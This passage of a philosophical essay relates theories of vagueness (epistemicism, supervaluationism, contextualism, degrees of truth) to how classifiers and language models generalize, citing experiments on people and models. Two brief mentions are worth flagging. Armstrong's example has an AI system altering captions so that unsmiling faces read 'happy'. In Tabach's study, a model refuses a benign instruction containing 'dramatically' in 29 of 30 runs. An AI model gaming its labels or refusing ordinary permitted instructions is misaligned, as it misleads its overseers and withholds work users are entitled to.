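Wilson explains the story by comparing people who use words to measuring instruments. A thermometer in sunlight responds to heat radiating from nearby objects as well as to air temperature, so it measures air temperature only under conditions its users take for granted. A robot that counts heads is such an instrument. In rooms of 100 square metres, its count measures density as well as it measures number, and nothing in its training shows which it is supposed to measure.

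### Mass before Einstein

Physics supplies a real case with the same structure. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, and that it partially referred to both. An object's proper mass is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass is larger by the factor

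1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of the earth around the sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light they differ by a quarter. Newtonians never had to choose between them.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* treats the pre-Newtonian use of "heavier than" in the same way. People before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, so if an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than one on the earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in their sense. An object with both more mass and more weight than another is determinately heavier. This notion of determinacy is very close to the supervaluationist's notion of supertruth.

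In that paper Field counts vagueness as one kind of indeterminacy among others, whereas Waismann and Maher keep the two apart. For a classifier, this choice of label matters less than Field's observation that the process can repeat. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, Einstein discovered the same about "more massive than", and later physicists may find further distinctions that nobody can state today. The supervaluationist guarantee for classifiers required a repertoire that contains every admissible sharpening, but nobody in 1700 could have included proper mass in it.

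Such indeterminacy is often harmless, however. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that scientific terms are imprecisely defined, but that this does not normally leave open what they refer to, so scientists need to refine them only in special cases. The robot's uncertainty between number and density is also harmless as long as every room measures 100 square metres.

### Plus and quus

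A more radical worry is that past use does not settle any new case, familiar or strange. Saul Kripke developed it in 1982 from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose a man has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, quus:

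*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If he wants to go on using the word as before, he should therefore answer 5. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but every sum the man has ever done is consistent with it. The sceptic allows him a perfect memory and complete knowledge of his own mind, and asks which fact shows that he meant plus. If he says that he learned a general rule, the sceptic reinterprets the words of the rule in the same way. If he says that he was disposed to give the sum, the sceptic replies that his dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for him to add. The sceptic then redefines quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. The argument also applies to the present, because if no fact made him mean plus yesterday, none does today.

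The sceptic's problem about "plus" differs from vagueness in three ways. "Plus" has no borderline cases. People answer 68 + 57 without the hesitation they show over Room A. And the sceptic's argument applies to every case outside a finite record, whereas vagueness affects only some.

| Case | Do past examples settle it? | Would competent speakers hesitate? |
|---|---|---|
| 68 + 57, for someone who has added only smaller numbers | no | no |
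| Room A: 52 people in 100 m² | no | yes |
| Room B: 30 people in 25 m² | no | no |
| Room C: 70 telepresence robots | no | probably |

The past examples (the sums the man has done, or the rooms the trainers labelled) settle none of the four cases, so a learner with nothing else to go on cannot tell the cases apart. All the training labels fit a rule on which a room is crowded if and only if it holds at least 50 people and measures exactly 100 square metres. This rule is the robot's version of quus. People reject it immediately, so a designer can exclude it from the repertoire. The sceptic would ask what makes those people right, but a designer can leave that question to philosophers, since it arises for every word, including the exact ones.

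### Sums that are too long

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the man's past sums. They argue that correct answers on any finite test do not show that a model has learned the rule. They trained several models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

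| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with extra numerical features | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with marked digit columns | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

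The last row comes from a change that shows the model which digits share a column but not how to carry. Stating the rule did not solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition, and its accuracy still fell from 90 per cent on five-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct answers followed the procedure correctly. All of these are small or older open models, so the figures do not show what the strongest current systems can do. Barman and colleagues expect that tools or closer supervision of the intermediate steps would extend the range.

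They consider several ways of answering the sceptic on a model's behalf:

- Training may give a model a disposition that covers new inputs. They reply that nobody can tell a disposition to add from a disposition to "quadd", and that nothing justifies the assumption that new inputs follow the same pattern as the old ones.
- Transformers, the kind of network behind these models, can in principle carry out any computation. They reply that this does not show that a model can learn new rules from examples.
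- A learner that accepts a universal statement until it meets a counterexample has to change its mind at most once. They reply that this assumes that the words keep their meaning as the examples multiply, which is just what the sceptic disputes.
- Kripke's own answer is that a use is correct if it survives correction by a community. They reply that other people hold a speaker to a rule continually, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.

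Barman and colleagues overstate the connection when they say that the plus and quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers. Kripke's argument gives no reason to expect errors, and it would apply equally to a program that never made one. To mark a 16-digit sum as wrong, a tester must also assume that the sum has a right answer, which the sceptic denies. The experiment does show that these models learned something other than addition. The two changes to Qwen3-0.6B suggest that the result depends heavily on how a learner represents numbers, since the plain model got none of the longer sums right. The experiment also shows that a classifier can fail badly on new inputs even when the concept is exact, so such a failure is not evidence that the concept is vague.

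Kripke's answer is more useful to a designer than the sceptical argument. People correct each other about sums and about small, packed rooms, so a designer can check a label for Room B against that practice. People have so far rarely corrected each other about whether telepresence robots make a crowd, so a designer has little practice to check that label against.

### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has proposed a way for a learner to notice such problems by itself. He describes it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for a podcast on AI safety. In one of his examples, an AI system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the caption always agree, so nothing in the pictures leads the system to distinguish them.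 It then gains the ability to change the captions, and produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong wants such a system to recognize that the two features no longer agree, and to generate a candidate rule for each.

Far too many features could serve as the basis for classification. Armstrong gives the example of a set of images that each show the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other. A zero above a zero has the label "zero", and a one above a one has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero could also be used to classify the images, as could hundreds of other fragments.

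Unlabelled images can narrow down which features matter, because they show which features vary independently. If many of the images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the left half of a digit has changed in the images and the right half has not, other features matter.

The robot could use the same method for Room B. It would learn from unlabelled pictures of rooms of many sizes that the number of people and their density can vary independently, and it could then ask the trainers about a room on which the two kinds of rule disagree. If they call Room B crowded, that one label eliminates all 20 headcount rules. But the method works only if the pictures contain the relevant difference. The robot cannot warn anyone about Room C if no picture shows a telepresence robot, which is the situation Waismann had in mind.

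Once the candidates are known, someone has to choose among them. Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. "Temperature", for example, has two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. He says inertial mass had only one successor, although he allows that physicists may have discarded others. On Field's account, it had two. Armstrong also cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful and relatively straight extension of a moral idea. But Wilson's islanders would see their later use as a straight extension of their earlier one in either version of their story, so apparent continuity in hindsight is weak evidence that the earlier use required the later one. Armstrong may agree, since he denies that human values have a hidden essence to discover.

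### Room B under the three theories

Room B counts as crowded under all three theories. If density is what matters, the eleven cutoffs from 45 to 55 people in 100 square metres become 0.45 to 0.55 people per square metre, and Room B, at 1.20, is far above all of them. An epistemicist can say that people can know Room B is crowded, because the word "crowded" would still have applied to it if usage had been slightly different. For a supervaluationist, Room B is a clear case, so rules that count people and ignore floor area were never admissible.

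A contextualist would add that the inspector and the host agree that Room B is crowded, since it is above both of their cutoffs. The inspector might still be content with the room, because 30 people can get through a door sooner than 52. But Graff requires every standard to fit the clear cases, so the inspector should then call the room safe rather than uncrowded.

The robot's error about Room B therefore comes from training labels that don't cover a case the word does cover, not from vagueness. A few labels for small rooms would correct the error under any of the theories.

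### Room C under the three theories

Room C is a borderline case without a sorites. One could try to construct one by starting with 70 people in a hall of 100 square metres and replacing them with robots one at a time. Up to the fifteenth replacement, the hall is crowded even if robots don't count, because at least 55 people remain. After that, whether it is crowded depends on whether robots count. The series ends at Room C, which is neither clearly crowded nor clearly uncrowded, so reasoning step by step to "Room C is crowded" leads to a debatable conclusion rather than the absurd one a sorites requires.

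For an epistemicist, the statement that Room C is crowded is still true or false. Williamson's default for evenly balanced use would make it false. But if people can tell that use is evenly balanced here, they can work out the answer, and the case is no longer unknowable. For a room with 52 people, the epistemicist can say that the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to tell how the balance lies. That is harder to say about telepresence robots, which speakers have barely discussed, although related uses might tip the balance, since people do call a shelf crowded with ornaments. Field finds it "beyond belief" that there was a hidden fact about whether people before Newton meant mass or weight, and a hidden fact about the robots is no easier to accept.

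Supervaluationists can say that the statement is neither true nor false. They need sharpenings that differ over what to count as well as over the cutoff:

| What counts | Room C | 70 robots, all switched off |
|---|---|---|
| human bodies in the room | 0 | 0 |
| people taking part in the meeting | 70 | 0 |
| anything person-sized that takes up floor space | 70 | 70 |

Room C is crowded on two of these and not on the other. Penumbral connections carry over too. On every row and every cutoff, if Room C is crowded, then so is a hall with 35 people and 35 robots taking part. The weak point is Fine's claim that the sharpenings are already part of the word's meaning, like notes in the margin of an unfinished picture. The notes for "crowded" may cover 50 people, but they probably don't cover telepresence. The rows of the table look more like proposals people could now adopt than parts of a meaning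 the word already had. A robot whose repertoire covers only the first row counts nobody and answers "not crowded" without any sign of doubt.

Contextualism adapts to Room C most easily, because a purpose can determine what to count as well as where to draw the line. An inspector who wants clear exits should count anything that blocks the way, while an engineer setting the ventilation should count only those who breathe. Each can get a definite answer from the same word. But contextualists explain how the line moves by appealing to verdicts on neighbouring cases or the attention speakers pay to small differences, and neither helps explain these answers. Contextualism also gives no answer if someone asks about Room C with no particular purpose.

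Shapiro and Roberts list what a community can do when a case like this arises. It can decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or let its use vary with the interests of different groups. It can also coin new terms, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot coin a term, so its designers have to notice when two labels are no longer enough and add a third.

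## What people and language models do with borderline cases

The claim that the robot's trainers would hesitate over Room C is a guess about how people talk. Philosophers of vagueness often rely on such guesses, and since the 1990s some have tested theirs by experiment. The results matter to anyone who trains a classifier, because the participants do much the same job as labellers.

### Asking people for the cutoff

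The most direct method is to ask people where the line is. Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and a colleague (1999) asked 652 students at Italian universities in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*. About half the students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall", and the others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In one study the averages were 179.6 and 164.1 centimetres, a gap of about 15 centimetres. For "old" they were 76.6 and 62.3 years. *The Experimental Approach to Vagueness* (Matthews, 2018) reports that gaps appeared in all 33 comparisons, and that only two were small enough that they could be due to chance.

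Supervaluationists would expect a gap, because the lowest height that is tall on every sharpening is above the highest that is tall on none. Bonini and colleagues offered an epistemicist explanation. If people believe that there is a line but do not know where it is, and would rather withhold a word wrongly than apply it wrongly, they will withhold it whenever a case might fall on the wrong side. To support this, they asked other students about phrases with an exact but unfamiliar boundary, such as "at least average height among 30-year-old Italians", and found gaps there too. They concluded that people think of "tall" as a word with a sharp boundary they cannot locate.

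The wording of the question probably caused the gaps. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, point out that the form first asked for the smallest height, but the blank students filled in asked only for some height at which a man, and anyone taller, counts as "tall", so 200 centimetres would be a true answer. The researchers gave some students in Calgary and Toronto the original questions and others a version that asked only for the smallest or greatest value.

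| Word | Wording | Smallest value that makes it true | Greatest value that makes it false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | original | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | gap |
| tall | revised | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm | overlap |
| old | original | 58.6 years | 52.3 years | gap |
| old | revised | 38.7 years | 43.7 years | no significant difference |
| long (film) | original | 144.5 min | 124.1 min | gap |
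| long (film) | revised | 99.4 min | 106.6 min | no significant difference |

The overlap for "tall" is no better evidence than the gaps were. One group's answers had a standard deviation of 68 centimetres, so some must have been implausible. Other students left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. Serchuk and colleagues add that a consistent epistemicist should also leave it blank, since nobody knows the answer. They doubt that any experiment of this kind can support a theory of vagueness. A labelling form that requires a number has the same defect, because most people will supply one whether or not they believe in it.

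### Six ways to answer

In another study, Serchuk and colleagues gave people more freedom. They told 174 students that Susan's wealth puts her somewhere between the clearly rich and the clearly non-rich, and asked them to describe the sentence "Susan is rich" by choosing one of six answers. Another 176 students judged a similar sentence with "heavy". Together, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Students | Share |
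|---|---|---|
| neither true nor false | 104 | 30% |
| partially true and partially false | 76 | 22% |
| false | 70 | 20% |
| true or false, but I don't know which | 42 | 12% |
| both true and false | 30 | 9% |
| true | 28 | 8% |

Only about one student in eight gave the epistemicist's answer. This counts against Bonini and colleagues' psychological claim that people treat a vague word as having a hidden boundary. It does not refute epistemicism itself, which is a theory about words and allows that speakers may be wrong about them.

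Supervaluationists have more trouble with another sentence in the same questionnaire, "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich". Both they and epistemicists count it as true, but only 32 per cent of the students did, and 39 per cent called it false. Keefe explains this by saying that people hear it as "Susan is either definitely rich or definitely not rich", which is false of a borderline case. Serchuk and colleagues found that people do not, in general, confuse plain statements with "definitely" statements. In both groups, 73 per cent called the "definitely" version false, but only 27 per cent called "Susan is rich" false, and only 13 per cent called the sentence with "heavy" false. People might still confuse the two in "either … or" sentences, as Keefe supposes, but Serchuk and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the "definitely" version of such a sentence.

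Small changes in the wording of a negation also mattered. More than half the students gave different answers to "Susan is not rich" and "It is not the case that Susan is rich", which logic textbooks usually treat as equivalent. Asking labellers whether a post "is not harmful" may therefore produce different data from asking whether it is harmful and reversing the answers.

### "Tall and not tall"

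In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture, rather than a description, of five men in a police line-up. The men's heights ranged from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, and the students marked statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". The man in the middle, at 5 feet 11 inches, was the borderline case. The figures for the last two statements are those Matthews reports.

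| Statement about the man of 5 ft 11 in | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% |

Nearly 45 per cent of the students said it was false that the man was tall, but only 25 per cent agreed that he was not tall. Alxatib and Pelletier take this as evidence for a gap, in which people reject both "tall" and "not tall". An epistemicist could again attribute the answers to caution, but cautious students should often have chosen "can't tell", and fewer than one in ten did for either statement.

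The result only partly supports supervaluationism, since almost 45 per cent accepted "tall and not tall", which is false on every sharpening. Similarly, the philosopher David Ripley found in 2011 that people were more willing to agree that a circle "both is and isn't near the square" when the distance was middling than when it was clearly short or long. But only 19 per cent of the students in Serchuk and colleagues' study accepted "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich". A picture may make such sentences easier to accept than a description does, though the two studies also gave participants different answer options.

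Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strong sense, true on every sharpening, and a weak one, true on at least one, and that listeners pick whichever makes the sentence sensible. "Tall and not tall" then means "tall on some sharpenings but not on all", or "borderline". This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The theory was meant to explain why some people accept "tall and not tall" while rejecting both "tall" and "not tall", but Matthews points out that only 11 of the 76 students did so. Most of those who accepted the contradiction called one half of it true and the other false.

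### Verdicts that change

People also disagree with their own earlier answers. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 people whether various things belonged to familiar categories. Sixteen said that a stroke is a disease and 14 said that it is not. When asked again a month later, 11 of them changed their answers. The group also split 16 to 14 over whether a pumpkin is a fruit, and eight later changed their answers. Nobody would have switched if everyone had a fixed cutoff, and about 15 would have if everyone had tossed a coin both times. Disagreement among labellers may therefore come partly from individuals who waver, as well as from groups with firm but different standards.

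Some changes in how people classify borderline cases follow a pattern. Raffman's early theory predicts that a speaker who switches from "blue" to "green" will also reclassify the last few shades they called blue. She tested this on 19 people by reversing the series as soon as they switched, so that they saw those shades again. According to Matthews, one person kept saying "green" for 15 shades and two did so for eight, but the average was under three. The effect is in the predicted direction, but the sample is too small to give the theory much support.

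Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley, in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, had people judge coloured squares running from blue to green and from yellow to orange, in both directions. People gave up the first colour word early, although the researchers had expected them to keep it too long. For example, they were more likely to call a middle square green when they had started from blue than when they had started from green. When people only had to say which end of the series a square resembled more, direction made no difference. Order therefore seems to affect how people use the words more than how they see the colours. Graff's similarity constraint would more naturally suggest that people switch late, since someone reluctant to separate neighbouring shades should keep the old word. But Matthews objects that Egré and colleagues could have fitted either result to their own theory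 that borderline shades fall under both words.

Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, asked whether smaller steps make people more likely to treat neighbouring cases alike. Forty native English speakers at Cambridge looked at sets of seven pictures, such as leaves fading from green to yellow, and ticked those that fitted a vague description such as "withered". Half of them saw sets in which neighbouring pictures differed by 10 units of colour or shape, and for the other half the difference was 5 units. The averages over six topics were:

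| Picture | Ticked, steps of 10 | Ticked, steps of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| clearest case | 93% | 95% |
| second clearest | 91% | 88% |
| third clearest | 76% | 61% |
| borderline case | 29% | 38% |
| each of three clear non-cases | under 7% | under 7% |

Huang concludes that people do not follow sorites reasoning, and that smaller steps do not make their verdicts more uniform. The table supports only the first conclusion. Hardly anyone ticked every picture through to the far end, but the largest drop between neighbouring pictures was 47 percentage points with large steps and at most 38 with small ones, so people did treat closer neighbours more alike. All seven pictures appeared together in random order, so the experiment was not a forced march and does not show what people would do if they had to judge the pictures one at a time.

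Huang's other experiment, with 60 new participants, gives contextualists better support. The borderline picture stayed the same while the pictures around it changed. 47 per cent ticked it when it looked more like the clear cases, and 32 per cent when it looked more like the clear non-cases. The effect did not appear in every topic, and for tomatoes and candles it was slightly reversed. Still, the result suggests that a labeller's verdict on a doubtful post will depend partly on the other posts in the batch.

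### How language models handle vague words

Language models learn from far more examples of usage than any person meets, yet they match human judgements more reliably on single attributes than on overall verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares people and models as judges on mostly contested cases, with topics such as choosing a stand mixer and explaining inflation. The majority of models agreed with the majority of people in 54 of 55 comparisons of single attributes, but in only 13 of 22 overall verdicts. People usually agreed with each other about the attributes and much less about the overall verdict, so the models had no firm human standard to match on the overall verdicts.

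*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that a rule's wording and purpose both affect models' verdicts on whether someone has broken it, as they do people's. Changing the instructions or the labels on the answer scale shifted the verdicts but did not remove this pattern.

A model that agrees with people on familiar cases may still disagree with them on new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models matched human ratings of 30 moral scenarios that may have been in their training data. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, and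 newer models may well notice the difference. The test is still useful for checking whether a model has learned a concept or only the examples.

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured what a model does when it has to turn a vague word into a number. In 6,620 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Ten words took turns in the place of "slightly". When the instruction did not state the current percentage, the ten words produced only five different typical settings:

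- "moderately" gave 45 per cent
- "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 per cent
- the stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 per cent

When the instruction did state the current percentage, this starting point explained about ten times as much of the variation as the choice of word. From 0 or 5 per cent, the model raised the share of time about 40 points more for strong words than for weak ones. From 75 per cent, it chose 80 per cent for all ten words. At 89 per cent, it refused to act on "dramatically" in 29 of 30 runs but obeyed "drastically" in 28 of 30, although Tabach had ranked the two words as equally strong.

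The dependence on the starting point looks like contextualism, but it may just be common sense, since nobody can raise 89 per cent by 40 points. Tabach did not test people on the same task, so it is unclear whether they would also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" alike. The study also did not include an instruction without an intensity word, so 50 per cent may simply be the model's default for any increase. The contrast between "dramatically" and "drastically" is harder to justify, because a user could hardly predict it from the meanings of the words.

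### Degrees of truth

Most classifiers work with a score between 0 and 1 before they give a verdict, which suggests a different theory of vagueness. According to degree theories, a statement about a borderline case is partly true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes an early writer who thought that questions about whether "heap" applies are "badly put" if they demand a yes or a no, and who replaced the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve of probability. Fuzzy logic, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh developed from 1965, uses a similar curve for degrees of truth. Its usual rules, where *t* is the degree of truth, are:

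- *t*(not P) = 1 − *t*(P)
- *t*(P and Q) = the smaller of *t*(P) and *t*(Q)
- *t*(P or Q) = the larger of *t*(P) and *t*(Q)
- *t*(if P then Q) = 1 if Q is at least as true as P, and otherwise 1 − (*t*(P) − *t*(Q))

Suppose "crowded" is completely false of a hall with 40 people and completely true of one with 60, and its degree of truth rises by 0.05 with each person added in between. The claim "if 52 people make it crowded, so do 51" is then true to degree 0.95. Every step of the sorites is at least that true, but 20 steps that each lose 0.05 lead from complete truth to complete falsehood. On this account, the argument is persuasive because people mistake nearly true premises for true ones.

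Brian Weatherson objected that the sorites is even more persuasive when its steps take the form "it is not the case that *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 do not", although fuzzy logic makes that version only about half true in the middle of the series. Serchuk and colleagues asked 243 students to rank the versions, and 63 per cent found the "if" form more persuasive than Weatherson's, as a degree theorist would hope. But 67 per cent preferred Weatherson's version to "either *n* grains are not a heap or *n* − 1 grains are", and fuzzy logic gives those two the same degree of truth. The "either … or" version may have ranked lower only because it is awkward to read.

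The rule for "and" faces a more serious problem. It makes "52 people are a crowd and 53 are not" true to degree 0.35, although Fine's penumbral connections require it to be false. It also implies that a statement formed with "and" is never truer than either of its parts. Egré and colleagues found the shade at which people accepted "yellow" and "orange" equally often. People accepted "yellow and orange" for that shade more often than either word alone, by an average of 12 percentage points. For blue and green the difference was 21 points. To defend the rule, a degree theorist would have to say that how readily people accept a statement does not measure its degree of truth.

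### What a score of 0.6 could mean

Twelve of the robot's 20 cutoffs make Room A crowded, so a natural score for "Room A is crowded" is 12/20, or 0.6. That number has four possible readings:

- **Credence about a hidden line.** One cutoff is correct, and the robot is 60 per cent confident that it is 52 or lower.
- **A share of sharpenings.** All 20 cutoffs are admissible, and 60 per cent of them make the room crowded. The statement is neither true nor false, as it would also be at 0.1 or 0.9.
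- **Variation across contexts.** The room is crowded by the standards in force on 60 per cent of the occasions when someone might ask.
- **A degree of truth.** The statement is six-tenths true, even for someone who knows all the facts and has fixed the context.

The score alone is not enough to determine which reading is right, but compound statements can distinguish degrees of truth from the other three. Credences, shares of sharpenings and shares of contexts all come from counting cutoffs, and each cutoff must apply to the whole statement.

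| Statement | Counting cutoffs | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Room A is crowded | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Room A is not crowded | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Room A is crowded and not crowded | 0 | 0.40 |
| Room A is crowded or it is not | 1 | 0.60 |
| Room A is crowded, but a room with 55 people is not | 0 | 0.25 |

Unrelated statements provide another test. Suppose "Jim is tall" and "Jim is bald" each score 0.5. If the two cutoffs are independent, "Jim is tall and bald" scores 0.25 by counting, but 0.5 as a degree of truth. Serchuk and colleagues cite MacFarlane's judgement that 0.5 is the natural answer.

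People's answers do not fit either column well. Many people reject "rich or not rich" and some accept "tall and not tall", which fits degrees of truth better than counting. But neither column allows "yellow and orange" to score higher than both its parts. Both also require the scores for "tall" and "not tall" to add up to 1, whereas the shares of Alxatib and Pelletier's students who called them true add up to only 0.71. The table omits a contextualist explanation for why some people accept "tall and not tall". If the standard can shift mid-sentence, the phrase can mean "tall by one standard and not by another", which is often true.

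A designer can test for variation across contexts by recording who is asking and why. If the inspector's score for Room A rises to nearly 1 and the host's falls to nearly 0, the original 0.6 came from mixing their standards. If one inspector with one purpose still says "crowded" six times in ten, that mixture does not explain the 0.6. A contextualist might reply that the inspector's standard changes from day to day, but this is hard to test without evidence of the change other than the verdicts themselves.

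More labels can show how much of a score comes from ordinary ignorance. Once the trainers have also labelled rooms with 44 and 55 people, Room A's score rises from 0.60 to 8/11, or 0.73. A credence can reasonably rise with new evidence, but a degree of truth should not, because labelling two other rooms does not make it truer that Room A is crowded. The original 0.60 was not a share of admissible sharpenings either, because some of the 20 cutoffs were never admissible. A score could be a degree of truth or a share of admissible sharpenings only if it has stopped changing as clear cases accumulate.

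No record of verdicts can show whether they reflect credence about where a hidden line falls or the share of sharpenings (ways of making the word precise) on which a statement is true. If both readings count the same cutoffs with the same weights, they give the same number for every statement, however complicated. They differ only over whether one of those cutoffs is the true one. Asking people does not settle this, because the 30 per cent who answered "neither true nor false" and the 12 per cent who answered "I don't know which" were giving their opinions on whether there is a true cutoff.

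A designer can still check a score without relying on any theory of vagueness. If a classifier gives 0.6 to a large number of rooms, about 60 per cent of the labels that people later give those rooms should be "crowded". A classifier that passes this test predicts labellers well, but the test does not show which of the four readings is right.

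## Which view gives "correct generalization" a definition

A classifier can accurately predict its labellers' judgments even if nobody has specified what would make its label for a new case correct. Each theory of vagueness provides an answer that a designer could use to define "correct generalization". Under these definitions, two classifiers that agree on every clear case can still differ in whether they generalize correctly.

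### Three definitions

Let *f* be the classifier and *x* any input it might receive. For an epistemicist, one rule *t* gives the true label of every input, so the definition is short:

*f* generalizes correctly if *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every *x*.

The logician Gottlob Frege demanded this kind of completeness from any word fit for rigorous reasoning. According to *Vagueness and Communication*, he thought such a word must either apply or fail to apply to every object, and that people would have to construct an artificial language to get such words. If epistemicists are right, ordinary words like "crowded" and "harmful" already meet this requirement.

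Supervaluationists have a set *S* of admissible sharpenings in place of the single rule:

*f* generalizes correctly if it never contradicts a label that every sharpening in *S* gives to *x*.

A classifier that always abstains meets this condition, so a designer would also require *f* to answer wherever the sharpenings agree. Where they disagree, a permissive version allows any output, and a strict version allows only "no verdict". To preserve penumbral connections, the permissive version also requires *f*'s labels, taken together, to fit a single member of *S*.

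Contextualists add the context *c* to the input:

*f* generalizes correctly if *f*(*x*, *c*) = *t*<sub>*c*</sub>(*x*) for every *x* and every context *c* it might meet,

where *t*<sub>*c*</sub> is the rule that follows from the standard in force in *c*.

Suppose that any cutoff from 45 to 55 people is admissible for rooms of 100 square metres. The fire inspector uses 45, the party host uses 55, and the hidden cutoff, if there is one, is 50. The table shows how many headcounts each of four classifiers gets wrong.

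| Classifier | Epistemicist | Supervaluationist, permissive | Supervaluationist, strict | Contextualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutoff 50 for everyone | none | none | 10 | 5 for each asker |
| cutoff 53 for everyone | 3 | none | 10 | 8 for the inspector, 2 for the host |
| no verdict from 45 to 54 | 10 unanswered | none | none | 10 unanswered for each asker |
| cutoff 45 for the inspector, 55 for the host | 5 for each asker | none, if judged separately for each asker | 10 for each asker | none |

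No classifier could pass all four tests, because an epistemicist requires a label for Room A and a strict supervaluationist forbids one. The last classifier passes the permissive test only if the tester judges its answers to the two people separately, since no single cutoff is consistent with both sets of answers.

### Existence, uniqueness and checking

| Definition | Is there a right output for every input? | Is there only one? | Can anyone check it? |
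|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicist | yes | yes | not from 45 to 54 people |
| Supervaluationist, permissive | yes | no, borderline cases have several | yes, for clear cases; elsewhere only consistency |
| Supervaluationist, strict | yes | yes | only if people can tell which cases are borderline |
| Contextualist | only if the context supplies a standard | yes, within one context | as far as people can state the standard |

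The strict supervaluationist definition treats "no verdict" as the right output for a borderline case, so it gives exactly one right output for every input, as the epistemicist's definition does. But applying it requires knowing where the borderline cases begin, which is also vague.

The epistemicist's definition is the only one that gives every room a right label, but near the cutoff nobody can tell which label is right. Suppose two firms sell classifiers with cutoffs of 50 and 53. If the hidden cutoff is 50 and all headcounts from 1 to 100 are equally common, the first classifier is right about every room and the second about 97 per cent of them. Buyers can't discover this, because the classifiers disagree only on rooms with 50, 51 or 52 people, and nobody knows the right labels for those rooms. Both classifiers therefore score 100 per cent on any test that uses known labels.

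Epistemicists can answer that many facts cannot be checked. For example, some exact number of people stood in a certain hall at noon on a day in 1850, although nobody counted them. But Wright argues that epistemicists must explain both why we cannot find the cutoffs and why we "lack any clear conception of what it would be to locate them". We know how someone could have counted the people in the hall, but we cannot describe an investigation that would find the cutoff for "crowded".

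Even so, a definition that nobody can check may help a buyer choose a classifier. If the hidden cutoff is between 45 and 55, a classifier with a cutoff of 50 is wrong about at most five headcounts, while one with a cutoff of 53 could be wrong about eight. An epistemicist therefore has a reason to prefer the middle of the range. A permissive supervaluationist has no such reason, since both classifiers are fully correct on that view. The permissive standard is fairly easy to meet, because a classifier that uses 55 because the venue wants to sell more tickets is fully correct too.

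*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) offers a way to think about differences of this kind through an imaginary man called Max. No amount of observation could reveal his response at one exact boundary value, and the question is whether that response matters for predicting or understanding what he does. If it had observable consequences, people could use them to find it. The choice between 50 and 53 does have consequences, since it determines who has to leave a room. But they show only which cutoff is safer or more convenient, not which one "crowded" means.

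### Why many sharpenings do not add up to one

It might seem that supervaluationists give up too early, and that a cleverer method could combine the sharpenings into a complete set of labels. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, show what such a method would have to sacrifice. They treat each sharpening as a complete, consistent list of verdicts, and look for a rule that turns any collection of such lists into one overall list. They impose five conditions:

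1. The rule works for every possible collection of lists.
2. Whatever follows logically from overall truths is itself an overall truth.
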